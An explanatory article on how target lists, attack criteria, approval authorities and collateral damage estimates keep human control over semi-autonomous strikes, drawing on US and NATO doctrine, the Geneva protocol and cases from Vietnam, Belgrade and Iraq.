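# Targeting lists and attack criteria as human control over semi-autonomous strikes

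## How lists and criteria control a semi-autonomous strike

Targeting means deciding what an armed force will attack, in what order and with which weapon. Some weapons now do part of that work after launch. They fly to an area, search it with a sensor, recognise a vehicle and steer into it, sometimes after losing the radio link to the person who launched them. Human control over such a strike depends mostly on decisions people made beforehand. A commander approves a target list, the set of targets the force may attack. The commander or a higher headquarters also sets attack criteria, the conditions that must hold before anyone strikes a listed target: how the attacker must identify it and with what certainty, how much civilian harm is acceptable, and where and when the strike may happen.

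### Who selected the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the White House has since ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to act on but does not itself fire. According to the international lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), at least one human decision stands between such a system's output and any use of force.

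A highly capable weapon can still be semi-autonomous. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the targets an operator has selected, time the shot and guide itself in, as long as a person decides what to engage. The Altius, a drone from the US arms maker Anduril, can by some accounts run an entire attack alone. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That procedure makes the drone semi-autonomous, and changing it could make the drone autonomous without any change to the hardware.

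Whether a strike is semi-autonomous depends partly on what counts as selecting a target. The Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An operator who picks out four tanks at the edge of a wood has selected a target group, but one who sets a weapon to attack any tank of that model in the valley has left the selection to the weapon. Just Security observes that Israel's Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous because its operators can send it to hunt for radars in general. The same drone could fairly be called semi-autonomous if it were sent after one radar that an analyst had located and a commander had approved.

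The definitions alone don't specify how precisely a person has to choose a target, which makes some real strikes hard to classify. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation, relayed in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, human operators directed the drone to the gas station, and software on board then picked the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from the wreckage, which held a small Nvidia computer and what appeared to be visual-recognition software, so they could be wrong. If they are right, a person selected the target if it was the gas station, and the software only chose an aim point, but the software selected the target if it was the tanks.

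The delay between spotting a target and reaching it causes a similar problem. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on a group that no longer exists, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. It is also unclear who would answer for the attack if it went wrong.

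### The five controls

The latest public US joint targeting doctrine dates from 2018, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. NATO's 2021 doctrine, which Sari describes at length, is a better guide to how the controls work together.

First, before a target goes on the target list, staff check the intelligence and lawyers check that the target is lawful. Two other lists limit the force's attacks. The no-strike list contains protected places, such as schools and hospitals, which nobody may attack unless they lose their protection and someone formally removes them from the list. The restricted target list contains valid targets that the force may attack only under stated conditions or with higher approval.

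A target list entry records a judgement about one object on one date. A warehouse that held rockets in March may hold displaced families in May, and the entry will stay the same unless somebody revises it. To guard against this, NATO doctrine requires positive identification. Before engaging, the operator must establish by eye, electronic sensor or other means that the object is the target on the list. With a weapon that finds its target only after launch, the operator must either make this check earlier, using older information, or leave it to the weapon's sensor.

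The list matters most in deliberate strikes, which staff use it to plan in advance. Dynamic strikes are against targets that appear, or that the force finds, too late for such planning. Some of these targets were already on file but nobody could locate them, while others were unexpected. Sari notes that the attacker applies the same kinds of criteria to a dynamic target, but through a shorter, less formal process. A target that has just appeared may not be on any list, in which case human control depends almost entirely on the other controls.

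Commanders then rank the approved targets by how much each strike would serve their objectives, because they never have enough aircraft, munitions or surveillance for everything on the list. This priority order determines which targets are attacked first, but not whether a given strike is safe or lawful at the moment of attack. It also goes out of date quickly. For example, a bridge is a valuable target before an enemy column crosses it but has very little value afterward. A weapon may do some of the ranking in flight and still be semi-autonomous, as long as a person selected all the targets it ranks.

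The certainty threshold is how sure the attacker must be that the target is what it is believed to be, or that no civilians will be harmed. An attacker can be nearly certain about the first while knowing little about the second. Thresholds can be set in words or as numbers. Software that proposes targets usually gives a confidence score, but the score may not match the actual likelihood that the recommendation is correct. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, imagines a commander who receives a recommendation with a confidence of 0.94 and has ninety seconds to approve it, thirty of them for the legal officer's advice. The figure is meaningful only if about 94 in 100 comparable recommendations turn out to be correct. Nobody can check that in ninety seconds, so someone must have tested it beforehand on similar cases.

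*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by Airwars, a group that campaigns on civilian harm, shows how a score threshold can work badly. In the story, a decision-support system rates a town's residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and it classes everyone at seven or above as a member. One man scores seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Airwars wrote the story to illustrate this problem, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. It does show that a person can set a threshold in advance without establishing whether the scores are reliable.

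A civilian casualty limit is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from higher in the chain of command. A strike that exceeds the limit can still go ahead if it gets that approval. US doctrine has called the limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Staff compare it with a collateral damage estimate, which they make by a set method before the strike. The limit applies to each strike separately, so it does not cap the total expected deaths. With a limit of three, a hundred strikes expected to kill two civilians each could all be approved at the lower level, for an expected toll of two hundred. The estimate covers only the people whom staff knew about, or assumed were present, when they made it.

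The last control is the approval authority, the person or rank entitled to order a given strike. In NATO operations the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, decides which sets of targets planners may consider, and sensitive targets go to strategic or national review. The article on The Cove proposes requiring a second approver for strikes that software recommends when the expected civilian harm passes a set level, though this is one writer's suggestion to army units, not doctrine. A US defence official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the operator and the officers above that operator, rather than the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. Requiring approval makes someone accountable for a strike, but it doesn't establish how much that person knew. Raising the rank of the approver may not help, since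 a general is often further from the evidence than the analyst who assembled it.

### The legal minimum

The law of armed conflict underlies these lists and criteria. Its main treaty text on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct operations only against the military side. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because those circumstances can change, an old listing is never enough by itself to show that an object is a military objective.

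Article 50 requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

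Article 57 turns these rules into duties for the people who plan and order attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least, so the law also slightly constrains the priority order.

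The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it is not a party. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty, contains some of the same rules. Sari notes that these include the duty to verify targets. There is some dispute over how much of the protocol's remaining detail is also customary law.

None of these articles specifies a number of acceptable deaths, a percentage of certainty or a military rank. Governments and commanders add those as policy, and can tighten or loosen them without changing the law. Meeting them therefore does not make a strike lawful. Suppose the limit is three expected civilian deaths, and staff expect an attack on an unimportant guard post to kill two civilians. The local commander may approve the attack under the policy, but it may still be illegal, because two deaths could well be excessive for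 so small a gain. An attack above the limit might also be proportionate if the military advantage were large enough. The limit determines only who must judge whether an attack is proportionate.

When an operator has chosen a semi-autonomous weapon's specific target in advance, the operator can and must verify it before launch. Sari argues that when the weapon is to find members of a category, nobody can complete the verification before launch, because the duty applies to the actual object attacked and no one yet knows which object that will be. By his account, the International Committee of the Red Cross takes the stricter view that the operator must finish verifying before launch in either case. An approved list appears to avoid this disagreement, but how well it does so depends on how much can change between verification and impact.

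### One munition and one radar truck

In a hypothetical case, a brigade wants to destroy a truck that carries an air-defence radar. It plans to use a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds its target and then dives into it. The commander's criteria require 95 per cent certainty about the target's identity, and higher approval if staff expect more than two civilian deaths. They also limit the search to an area two kilometres across and rule out any attack later than forty minutes after launch.

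| Time | Event | What a person decides | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The commander approves the truck as fourth on the list | That it is a lawful target and worth a munition | Nothing yet |
| 09:10 | A surveillance drone films a truck beside an orchard | An analyst judges, with 95 per cent certainty, that it is the listed one | The truck has moved since 06:00 |
| 09:25 | Staff estimate at most one civilian death, at a nearby farmhouse | The brigade commander accepts the risk and approves the strike | The film is 15 minutes old |
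| 09:30 | An operator loads the search area and the target's signature | The operator launches | The film is 20 minutes old |
| 09:45 | Jamming cuts the radio link | Nothing; nobody can now call the munition off | Anyone may have come or gone |
| 09:55 | The seeker switches on, finds a match, and the munition dives | Nothing | The film is 45 minutes old |

Every human decision meets the criteria, but crews of radar trucks move often because they expect attacks like this one. If one truck in five drives off within 45 minutes, the chance that the listed truck is still beside the orchard when the seeker switches on is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent. This is 19 points below the commander's threshold of 95 per cent, entirely because of the delay.

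In the other 24 per cent of cases, the outcome depends on what else is in the search area. If nothing there resembles a radar truck, the munition should abandon the attack when the forty minutes run out. The Department of Defense requires weapons to finish within the time and area their commanders intended, or else to stop or seek the operator's input. With the link down, the munition can only stop. If a second radar truck has pulled in, the munition may destroy a military vehicle that no one selected. If the closest match is a well-driller's lorry with a folded mast, the munition may attack it and kill a civilian.

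The munition could count as semi-autonomous in all of these outcomes, since the definition depends on what its users intend it to engage. For homing weapons that lock on after launch, the directive relies on tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The category thus depends on the users' forecast of what will be in the orchard at that moment, which they may make carefully or carelessly.

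The civilian estimate goes out of date in the same way. The figure of one death was based on the farmhouse. If a minibus of fruit pickers parks beside the truck at 09:50, that figure no longer holds, and the munition cannot revise it. With a working link, the operator might see the minibus, and article 57 would then require the operator to break off the attack. After 09:45 no one can check. The brigade could have planned for this by filming the orchard again just before launch, allowing ten minutes instead of forty, drawing a smaller search area, or keeping the munition for a place where no lorry or minibus was likely to turn up.

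If a decision-support system finds the truck in the film at 09:10, the table hardly changes. The same people approve the same strike at the same times, and the munition is as autonomous as before. But the analyst now accepts or rejects the software's answer about what the truck is, instead of working it out.

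## 1965–2003: Target approval from Vietnam to Iraq

Long before software proposed any targets, the people who approved strikes relied on others to identify them. During the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers chose targets in North Vietnam at lunch meetings. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, U.S. military staffs reviewed targets under a written procedure and sent only the most sensitive ones to Washington.

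### Lunch at the White House

Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, began on 2 March 1965 and lasted 43 months. In the first raid, 123 American and South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a supply depot and a minor naval base (Parks, 1982). By the end, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force and Navy had flown more than 350,000 combat sorties.

Johnson and his advisers did much of the target selection at his Tuesday lunch. *The Tuesday Lunch* (1967) describes a meeting that lasted about two hours, sometimes took place twice a week and accounted for a good share of all foreign policy decisions. The regular members included Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, and the CIA director sometimes came. The description names no military officer, though General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the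 Joint Chiefs of Staff, appears in the State Department's *Notes of Meeting* for a White House lunch in 1968, just after Johnson had cut back the bombing.

The White House controlled both what aircraft could bomb and where. According to the notes from 1968, over 90 per cent of sorties were within 50 miles of the demilitarised zone between North and South Vietnam, and bombing north of the 20th parallel was prohibited. The popular history site HistoryNet says the White House also dictated flight paths, and quotes Johnson's boast: "They can't hit an outhouse without my permission!" The boast may have been embellished, but it fits Parks's account, in which pilots and their commanders complained of unwarranted restrictions on targets and on how they could attack them, while senior civilian officials denied that there were any.

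The complaints reflected a disagreement about what the bombing was for. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the Joint Chiefs consistently argued that only dramatic and forceful bombing would put real pressure on North Vietnam. Most civilian officials preferred to increase the pressure gradually, so that the North would fear what was still to come. By the civilians' reasoning, leaving a factory off the target list preserved a useful threat, while by the Joint Chiefs' reasoning it wasted time.

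Commanders had to wait at least until President Johnson's next Tuesday lunch for a decision on a new request, and a refusal could stand for months. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* recounts that in January 1967, nearly two years into the bombing campaign, the US Pacific commander was again asking Washington to approve a wider list of targets.

The president was well placed to judge whether a strike near Hanoi was worth the political risk, and no air force officer could have made that judgement for him. But neither the president nor the others approving targets could tell whether a particular warehouse still held ammunition, so they had to trust the military staffs who had proposed it as a target.

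### Baghdad and Kosovo

In the 1991 Gulf War, staff officers chose most of the targets. They kept a master target list and drew each day's attacks from it. They also had a list of places to avoid, the joint no-fire target list, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Pamphlet 14-210 USAF Intel Targeting Guide* reproduces in its discussion of how to validate a target.

The bombing of the Al Firdos bunker, in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad, pushed target approval back up the chain of command. Planners had listed the bunker as a military command and communications post, but civilians were using it as an air-raid shelter, and the bombs killed hundreds of them. Afterwards, a more senior officer controlled the list of targets in Baghdad and could decide that a building there wasn't worth the risk, but the change gave nobody better information about who was inside. Army officers have continued to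 study the strike, including West, whose *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* was meant to help staffs take account of civilians in planning.

In Kosovo in 1999, target approval was a diplomatic problem. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March with aircraft from 13 of its 19 members. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* describes a plan for a few days of strikes on about 50 preapproved targets, such as air-defence sites, communications relays and ammunition dumps. The campaign lasted 78 days, so planners had to find most of their targets and get them approved during the war.

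Allied governments could veto targets. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air war, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War* that he would have attacked Belgrade and "turned the lights out" on the first night. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the need to hold the alliance together had led to departures from US doctrine, which troubled many American commanders. It also found that the allies stayed united, achieved their goals and lost nobody in combat. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* is harsher, calling the campaign a "suboptimal use of air power" that strategic and operational failings prolonged.

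Both judgements can be right, because a veto slows the bombing but may also keep the vetoing government in the war. A veto does not correct errors in the file on a target that every government approves.

### The wrong building in Belgrade

One such target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav armed forces. It was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The fullest account of the error is the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), which the agency's director, George Tenet, gave to a committee of Congress.

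Intelligence officers began to consider the headquarters as a target in March. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but a bomber crew needs coordinates. In mid-April they consulted three maps: two local commercial ones, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None marked the headquarters or showed the Chinese embassy where it then stood.

An officer then estimated the position with intersection and resection, techniques that the US military teaches for land navigation. They give the approximate location of a distant point from its relation to known ones, but Tenet said that nobody should use them to aim a bomb. The estimate fell on the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

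The nomination went through three review meetings at the CIA, where nobody explained or asked how the officer had arrived at the location. The file went forward with no warning that the position was an estimate, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed that it was accurate. They checked the coordinates against a database, but an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered the target's location there, so they were in effect comparing the file with itself, a process Tenet called circular.

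Reviewers who compare a location only with a copy of itself can't catch a wrong one, however many of them there are. If three reviewers instead worked independently and each caught four wrong locations out of five, a wrong location would have only a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of getting past all three.

The no-strike check failed for a separate reason. Staff ran the location through several databases to see whether an embassy, hospital, school or place of worship was nearby. They found nothing, because every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Satellite pictures also showed no flags or seals on the building.

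Many people in the US government could have corrected the record. American officials had visited the new embassy several times, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody entered it in the targeting databases. Tenet said the databases existed to catalogue targets rather than places to avoid, and that maintaining them was dull work that managers often cut first when money was tight.

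According to Tenet, a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake about the headquarters. A no-strike list can therefore show that a target has been misidentified, as well as warn of protected places near it. But it works only if the data are complete. A reviewer who finds nothing on the list cannot tell whether there is nothing protected nearby or nobody recorded it. The gap in the data would have mattered even if the officer had located the right building, because NATO would then have bombed a site 300 metres from an embassy that its planners believed to be four miles away.

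One intelligence officer who did not work on the target did notice a problem when he heard about the nomination by chance. He remembered seeing that the headquarters was a block away from the marked spot. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he didn't manage to pass it on before he left for two days of training. He did not yet know that the headquarters was on the target list.

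He returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the strike was due that night. He couldn't reach his first contact in Naples, and a second officer there told him that the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain his concern, but people in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. A B-2 bomber struck soon afterwards and killed people in the embassy. No senior manager who might have stopped the attack had heard of the problem.

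The reviewers had about three weeks between the work on the file in mid-April and the strike, and Tenet declined to blame time pressure. A longer review of the same kind would probably have produced the same result, because nobody was checking how the location had been found.

Tenet's account comes from the agency that made the mistake, but nearly every part of it embarrasses that agency, which makes it somewhat more credible. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering had already given the American explanation to the Chinese government on 17 June, in a presentation that the State Department released as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). Beijing did not accept the apology, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called the CIA's story "goofy".

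The U.S. government promised that agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, that database staff would make critical updates faster, and that in future wars it would ask other governments where their buildings were. According to Time, the CIA quickly withdrew from targeting.

### From nomination to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the procedure that US forces developed for such decisions. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest public one. The joint force commander, who leads the land, sea and air forces in an operation, is in charge. Staff check targets against the law and the rules of engagement, which are the force's standing orders on when and how it may fight.

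| Step | What people do | What they can catch | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The commander states the aims, the priorities and how attackers must identify targets | A type of target that would not help the campaign | The intelligence picture of the enemy |
| Nomination | Analysts propose a target and build a file on its function, location and aim points | Missing or contradictory facts | The maps, images and reports they use |
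| Vetting | Intelligence agencies check what the target is and does | A civilian site that analysts took for a military one | Any source they share with those analysts |
| Validation | A board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement | An unlawful or useless target | That the file describes the real place |
| Listing | Staff enter the target on an unrestricted or a restricted list | A target that needs special conditions, or a protected place | That the no-strike data are complete |
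| Approval | The commander accepts, rejects or changes the ranked list | Wrong priorities or too much risk | The identity, the location and the estimate of civilian harm |
| Assignment | Planners match forces and weapons to the targets | A strike that the force cannot carry out | The coordinates |
| Assessment | Analysts examine the result | A miss, too little damage, or harm to civilians | That the target was the right one |

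A target is nominated twice. Analysts first propose it for study. After it passes validation, a commander or agency proposes it for attack within a set period. It can stay on file for a long time between the two nominations.

Vetting could help prevent another mistake like the one in Belgrade, but it is optional. The commander orders it for targets that seem especially easy to misjudge, or that may have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because, they say, it would overload the intelligence agencies and take attention away from the riskiest cases. That is a reasonable worry in a campaign with thousands of targets, but it means somebody has to suspect a problem before ordering the check that might find it. The procurement headquarters in Belgrade was a government office with a known address and an obvious military role, so it might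 well have seemed not to need vetting. Even when a target is vetted, the agencies only tell the commander how uncertain it is, and the commander still decides whether to strike.

Lawyers review targets during validation, but they can judge only the target that the file describes. A lawyer who read the Belgrade file would have been right to conclude that the procurement headquarters was a lawful target, even though the coordinates were wrong.

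A valid target then goes on the joint target list or the restricted list, which limits how targets may be attacked. The commander might forbid cluster munitions against one target, for example, or protect the enemy's mobile phone towers because friendly forces use them too. Staff are supposed to update the no-strike list continuously. The Joint Chiefs caution commanders about taking targets off a list. If a plan depends on cutting an air-defence network at five points, removing one of them may make the other four strikes pointless. An ally who vetoes a single target in a campaign like Kosovo can unintentionally have this effect.

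Before the commander decides, staff choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Some strikes still go to the defence secretary or the president for approval, usually because they are likely to cause exceptionally serious civilian harm, diplomatic consequences or environmental damage. These referrals are roughly what remains of the Tuesday lunch system of target approval. A civilian casualty limit, such as the one US forces used in Iraq in 2003, helps determine which strikes are referred. The commander approves the other targets as a ranked list for a period of operations, and may delegate that approval.

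Assessment after a strike can prevent a second attack, though not the harm already done. Analysts check whether the weapon hit, how much damage it did and whether the force needs to attack again. Judged only on these points, the Belgrade strike succeeded, because the bomber hit the building in the target file, and discovering the error required knowing whose building it was.

The 2018 doctrine describes one national database that holds every target list and no-strike list, along with the text in the target files, and copies its contents between hundreds of sites around the world. This saves staffs from working with scattered and conflicting records. In 1999, however, the databases all had the embassy in the same wrong place. If an analyst makes such an error in the national database now, it will reach every headquarters, and staffs won't catch it by comparing their records. The Joint Chiefs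 warn against relying on automation for expertise. They give the example of weather data that pass from machine to machine and reach a planner who doesn't know how good they are, or whether a forecaster has looked at them.

### The cut-off line

Weapons are usually in short supply, so an approved target may not be struck. Staff rank approved targets by how critical each one is to the enemy and how vulnerable it is to attack. How critical a target is depends partly on how soon the enemy would feel its loss and how quickly they could repair it. Destroying a refinery may do enormous damage, but an army with sixty days of stored fuel can keep driving for two months. A commander who needs to halt an offensive this week would rank the refinery below a small ammunition depot behind the front, but might reverse that order if the aim were to weaken the enemy over a year.

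The air component, in consultation with the other forces, usually merges all the nominations into a single list and draws a cut-off line where resources are expected to run out. If there are sixty targets for one day, each needs two bombs, and eighty bombs are available, the line falls below the fortieth target. The other twenty are still valid, and staff can nominate them again for the following day.

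The line is only a forecast of which targets the force will strike. If a mobile missile launcher appears at noon and the force uses four bombs on it, targets 39 and 40 may not be struck. If cloud covers several targets near the top, the force may attack number 45 instead. Planners can also strike out of order because an aircraft is already in the area or one attack has to open the way for another. The U.S. Army's older manual, *FM 6-20-10*, treated the line as showing which targets the force would not strike. Under the 2018 doctrine, the force may still hit targets below the line, and being above it does not guarantee that a target will be struck.

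The shortage of weapons also acts as an unofficial filter. A doubtful target with little military value may pass validation but never be attacked, because there are always better targets for the bombs. If bombs become plentiful, the force moves further down the list and starts to attack such targets, even though the rules are no looser. Validation then has to stop the bad targets that the shortage used to keep out.

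### How fast the list turns over

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set no fixed length for the whole targeting cycle, from objectives to assessment. Its steps can overlap, and developing a complicated target can take far longer than approving it. The approval meetings, however, follow a regular schedule. In the doctrine's sample agenda, a targeting board reviews the past 24 hours, hears the commander's guidance for the next 72, and goes over the plan for the next 24 before it approves the ranked list. This is the board's last chance to change priorities before the strikes. If a long time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns.

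The edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* that replaced the January 2002 edition introduced the division between deliberate and dynamic targeting into the doctrine. A dynamic target may appear and vanish within a day. To strike one, the force has to find it, fix its position, track it, decide how to attack, engage it and assess the result. Staff still validate the target as part of deciding how to attack, although they may know less about it than about a target on the planned list.

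The amount of checking depends on where the target came from. A launcher already on the target list has a file and an earlier validation, so the crew and their headquarters mostly have to confirm that it is the same launcher and that nothing important has changed. An unexpected vehicle has no file or earlier validation. If the aircraft that spots it is also armed, the same crew may find, identify and attack it, with a much shorter approval process before the attack. The staff who would have spent days building a file then have to rely on what the crew can tell them.

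## 2003–2014: Estimating and limiting civilian deaths

A strike on a lawful target can still harm civilians nearby. Until 2001, US commanders mostly decided for themselves how much civilian harm a strike could justify. By the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the decision depended partly on staff estimates of civilian casualties. If the estimate was above thirty, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorise the strike himself.

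That figure appears in *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of *Off Target*, Human Rights Watch's report on the invasion. Human Rights Watch's *Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003) defines casualties as the dead and the wounded together, and the US military's written method also counts both, although people often describe such limits as numbers of deaths. An estimate of thirty casualties might therefore mean five deaths and twenty-five injuries, or the reverse.

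### A number to settle an argument

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, traces the limit to a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. He told the trade publication Defense Daily that on 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, the operators of an armed Predator drone found Omar getting into a car in Kandahar. Lieutenant General Chuck Wald wanted to fire. A lawyer at US Central Command, the Florida headquarters that ran the war, objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

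Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits for civilian deaths in advance. If the limit was six and four people stood near the target, the commander could go ahead and tell the lawyers to stand down. According to Gersten, this led to the limit of thirty in Iraq.

His account is one man's memory, and he thinks such limits were a mistake. But if he is right, the officers who introduced the number wanted it at least partly as a permission, so that a commander would know when he no longer had to argue.

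### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

The system seems to have worked fairly well for targets that planners had chosen before the war. Staff made the estimates months ahead, using a computer model to find the weapon, fuse, angle of attack and time of day that would achieve the strike's purpose with the fewest civilian casualties. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that 24 to 28 targets with high estimates were referred to President George W. Bush, and that the force struck 20 of them. Planners had started with more than 11,000 aim points, and the official said they dropped many and found less harmful ways to hit many others. At that stage, the threat of a referral may have done more good than the referrals themselves. After a month of investigation in Iraq, Human Rights Watch concluded that most air strikes had caused little harm to civilians.

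Strikes on Iraqi leaders were the main exception. None of the fifty US strikes killed the intended person, and the four that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians and injured dozens more. The Pentagon acknowledged aiming at fifty "high-value" targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*.

Intelligence officers had located many of the leaders through their satellite phones, but only to within 100 metres. A caller could have been anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres, which in a city can hold many homes. A precision bomb would hit the coordinates it was given, but could miss a leader who was three houses away or had lent his phone to someone else. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command also failed to adequately estimate civilian harm for all these strikes, because it believed it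 had no time.

Better estimates alone would not have stopped these strikes. The Iraq war's opening strike, on a farm in Baghdad where the CIA thought Saddam Hussein was staying, caused fifteen civilian casualties. That was half the limit of thirty, so even with a perfect forecast, the number of casualties alone would not have required Rumsfeld's approval.

The limit applied only to expected civilian harm, but the main weakness was in the estimate of military gain. An attack on a leader has a high military value if he is there and almost none if he isn't, so a commander should discount the value by the chance that he is absent. That chance was evidently large. If each strike had independently had even a one-in-ten chance of killing its target, the chance of all fifty failing would have been about 0.5 per cent (0.9 to the fiftieth power). Nobody drew this conclusion during the main fighting,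 partly because the assessment of past strikes, which a Central Command official called "broken", could not keep up.

### The five levels

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), issued six years after the invasion, is a public edition of the US military's procedure for making these estimates. An analyst works through up to five levels, each of which gives a result of "low" or "high". A low result normally ends the process, while a high one sends the analyst to the next level, where the force must accept tighter restrictions on how it attacks.

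| Level | What the analyst asks | Main inputs | What a low result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this a valid target, and is anything protected within range of any conventional weapon? | The target's function and boundary, the no-strike list, recent images | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Would precision-guided weapons in general keep nearby civilian places out of danger? | Distances from each aim point | Precision-guided weapons only |
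| 3 | Would a particular warhead and fuse do so? | The weapon chosen, the same distances | That warhead or a less far-reaching one |
| 4 | Would neighbouring buildings withstand the blast if the warhead exploded underground or inside the target? | How the neighbours are built | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuse and a set direction of attack |
| 5 | How many civilians would the strike kill or injure? | The size and use of buildings, and the population by day, by night and at special events | Approval without referral to Washington |

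At level 5, the analyst compares the casualty estimate with the civilian casualty limit in the rules of engagement. An estimate at or below the limit counts as low. If the estimate is above the limit, the strike needs approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that authority.

Some targets must go to level 5 whatever weapon the attacker chooses. They include places whose destruction could release a toxic cloud or cause a flood, and buildings with both military and civilian uses, such as a government media centre. Unless intelligence analysts have made a better estimate, staff count everyone they expect to be inside a dual-use building as a civilian casualty.

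For most other strikes, nobody counts people. The Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) shows no expected casualties for the first four levels. But a strike rated "low" can still harm civilians. In the first three levels, the analyst looks for civilians inside a radius beyond which a person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious or fatal wound. Twenty people just outside that radius could suffer one or two such wounds between them, and the strike would still have no casualty estimate. The method partly offsets this by rounding the distances up and assuming the least accurate guidance system for each precision warhead.

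### One workshop, by day and by night

Suppose a militia has its headquarters next to a two-storey textile workshop. No available weapon can destroy the headquarters without endangering the workshop, so an analyst has to estimate casualties there.

The calculation is short:

estimated casualties = (floor area in danger ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of those people that the analyst expects the strike to kill or injure. The US method allows only two values: 1 for people outdoors or in buildings that reach into the inner half of the danger radius, and 0.25 for people in buildings that touch only the outer half.

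The workshop has two floors, each 100 by 60 feet, for a total of 12,000 square feet. Half of that area is within the danger radius, entirely in its outer half. The limit is five casualties.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area in danger | 6,000 sq ft | 6,000 sq ft |
| People per 1,000 sq ft | 4 | 0.5 |
| People in that area | 24 | 3 |
| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimate | 6 | 0.75, rounded up to 1 |
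| Result against a limit of 5 | High | Low |
| Who may approve | The defence secretary or the president | The regional commander or a delegate |

By waiting for dark, the commander avoids five likely casualties and a referral to Washington, which is how the method is meant to work. If the building were a block of flats, the casualty estimate might well be higher at night than by day.

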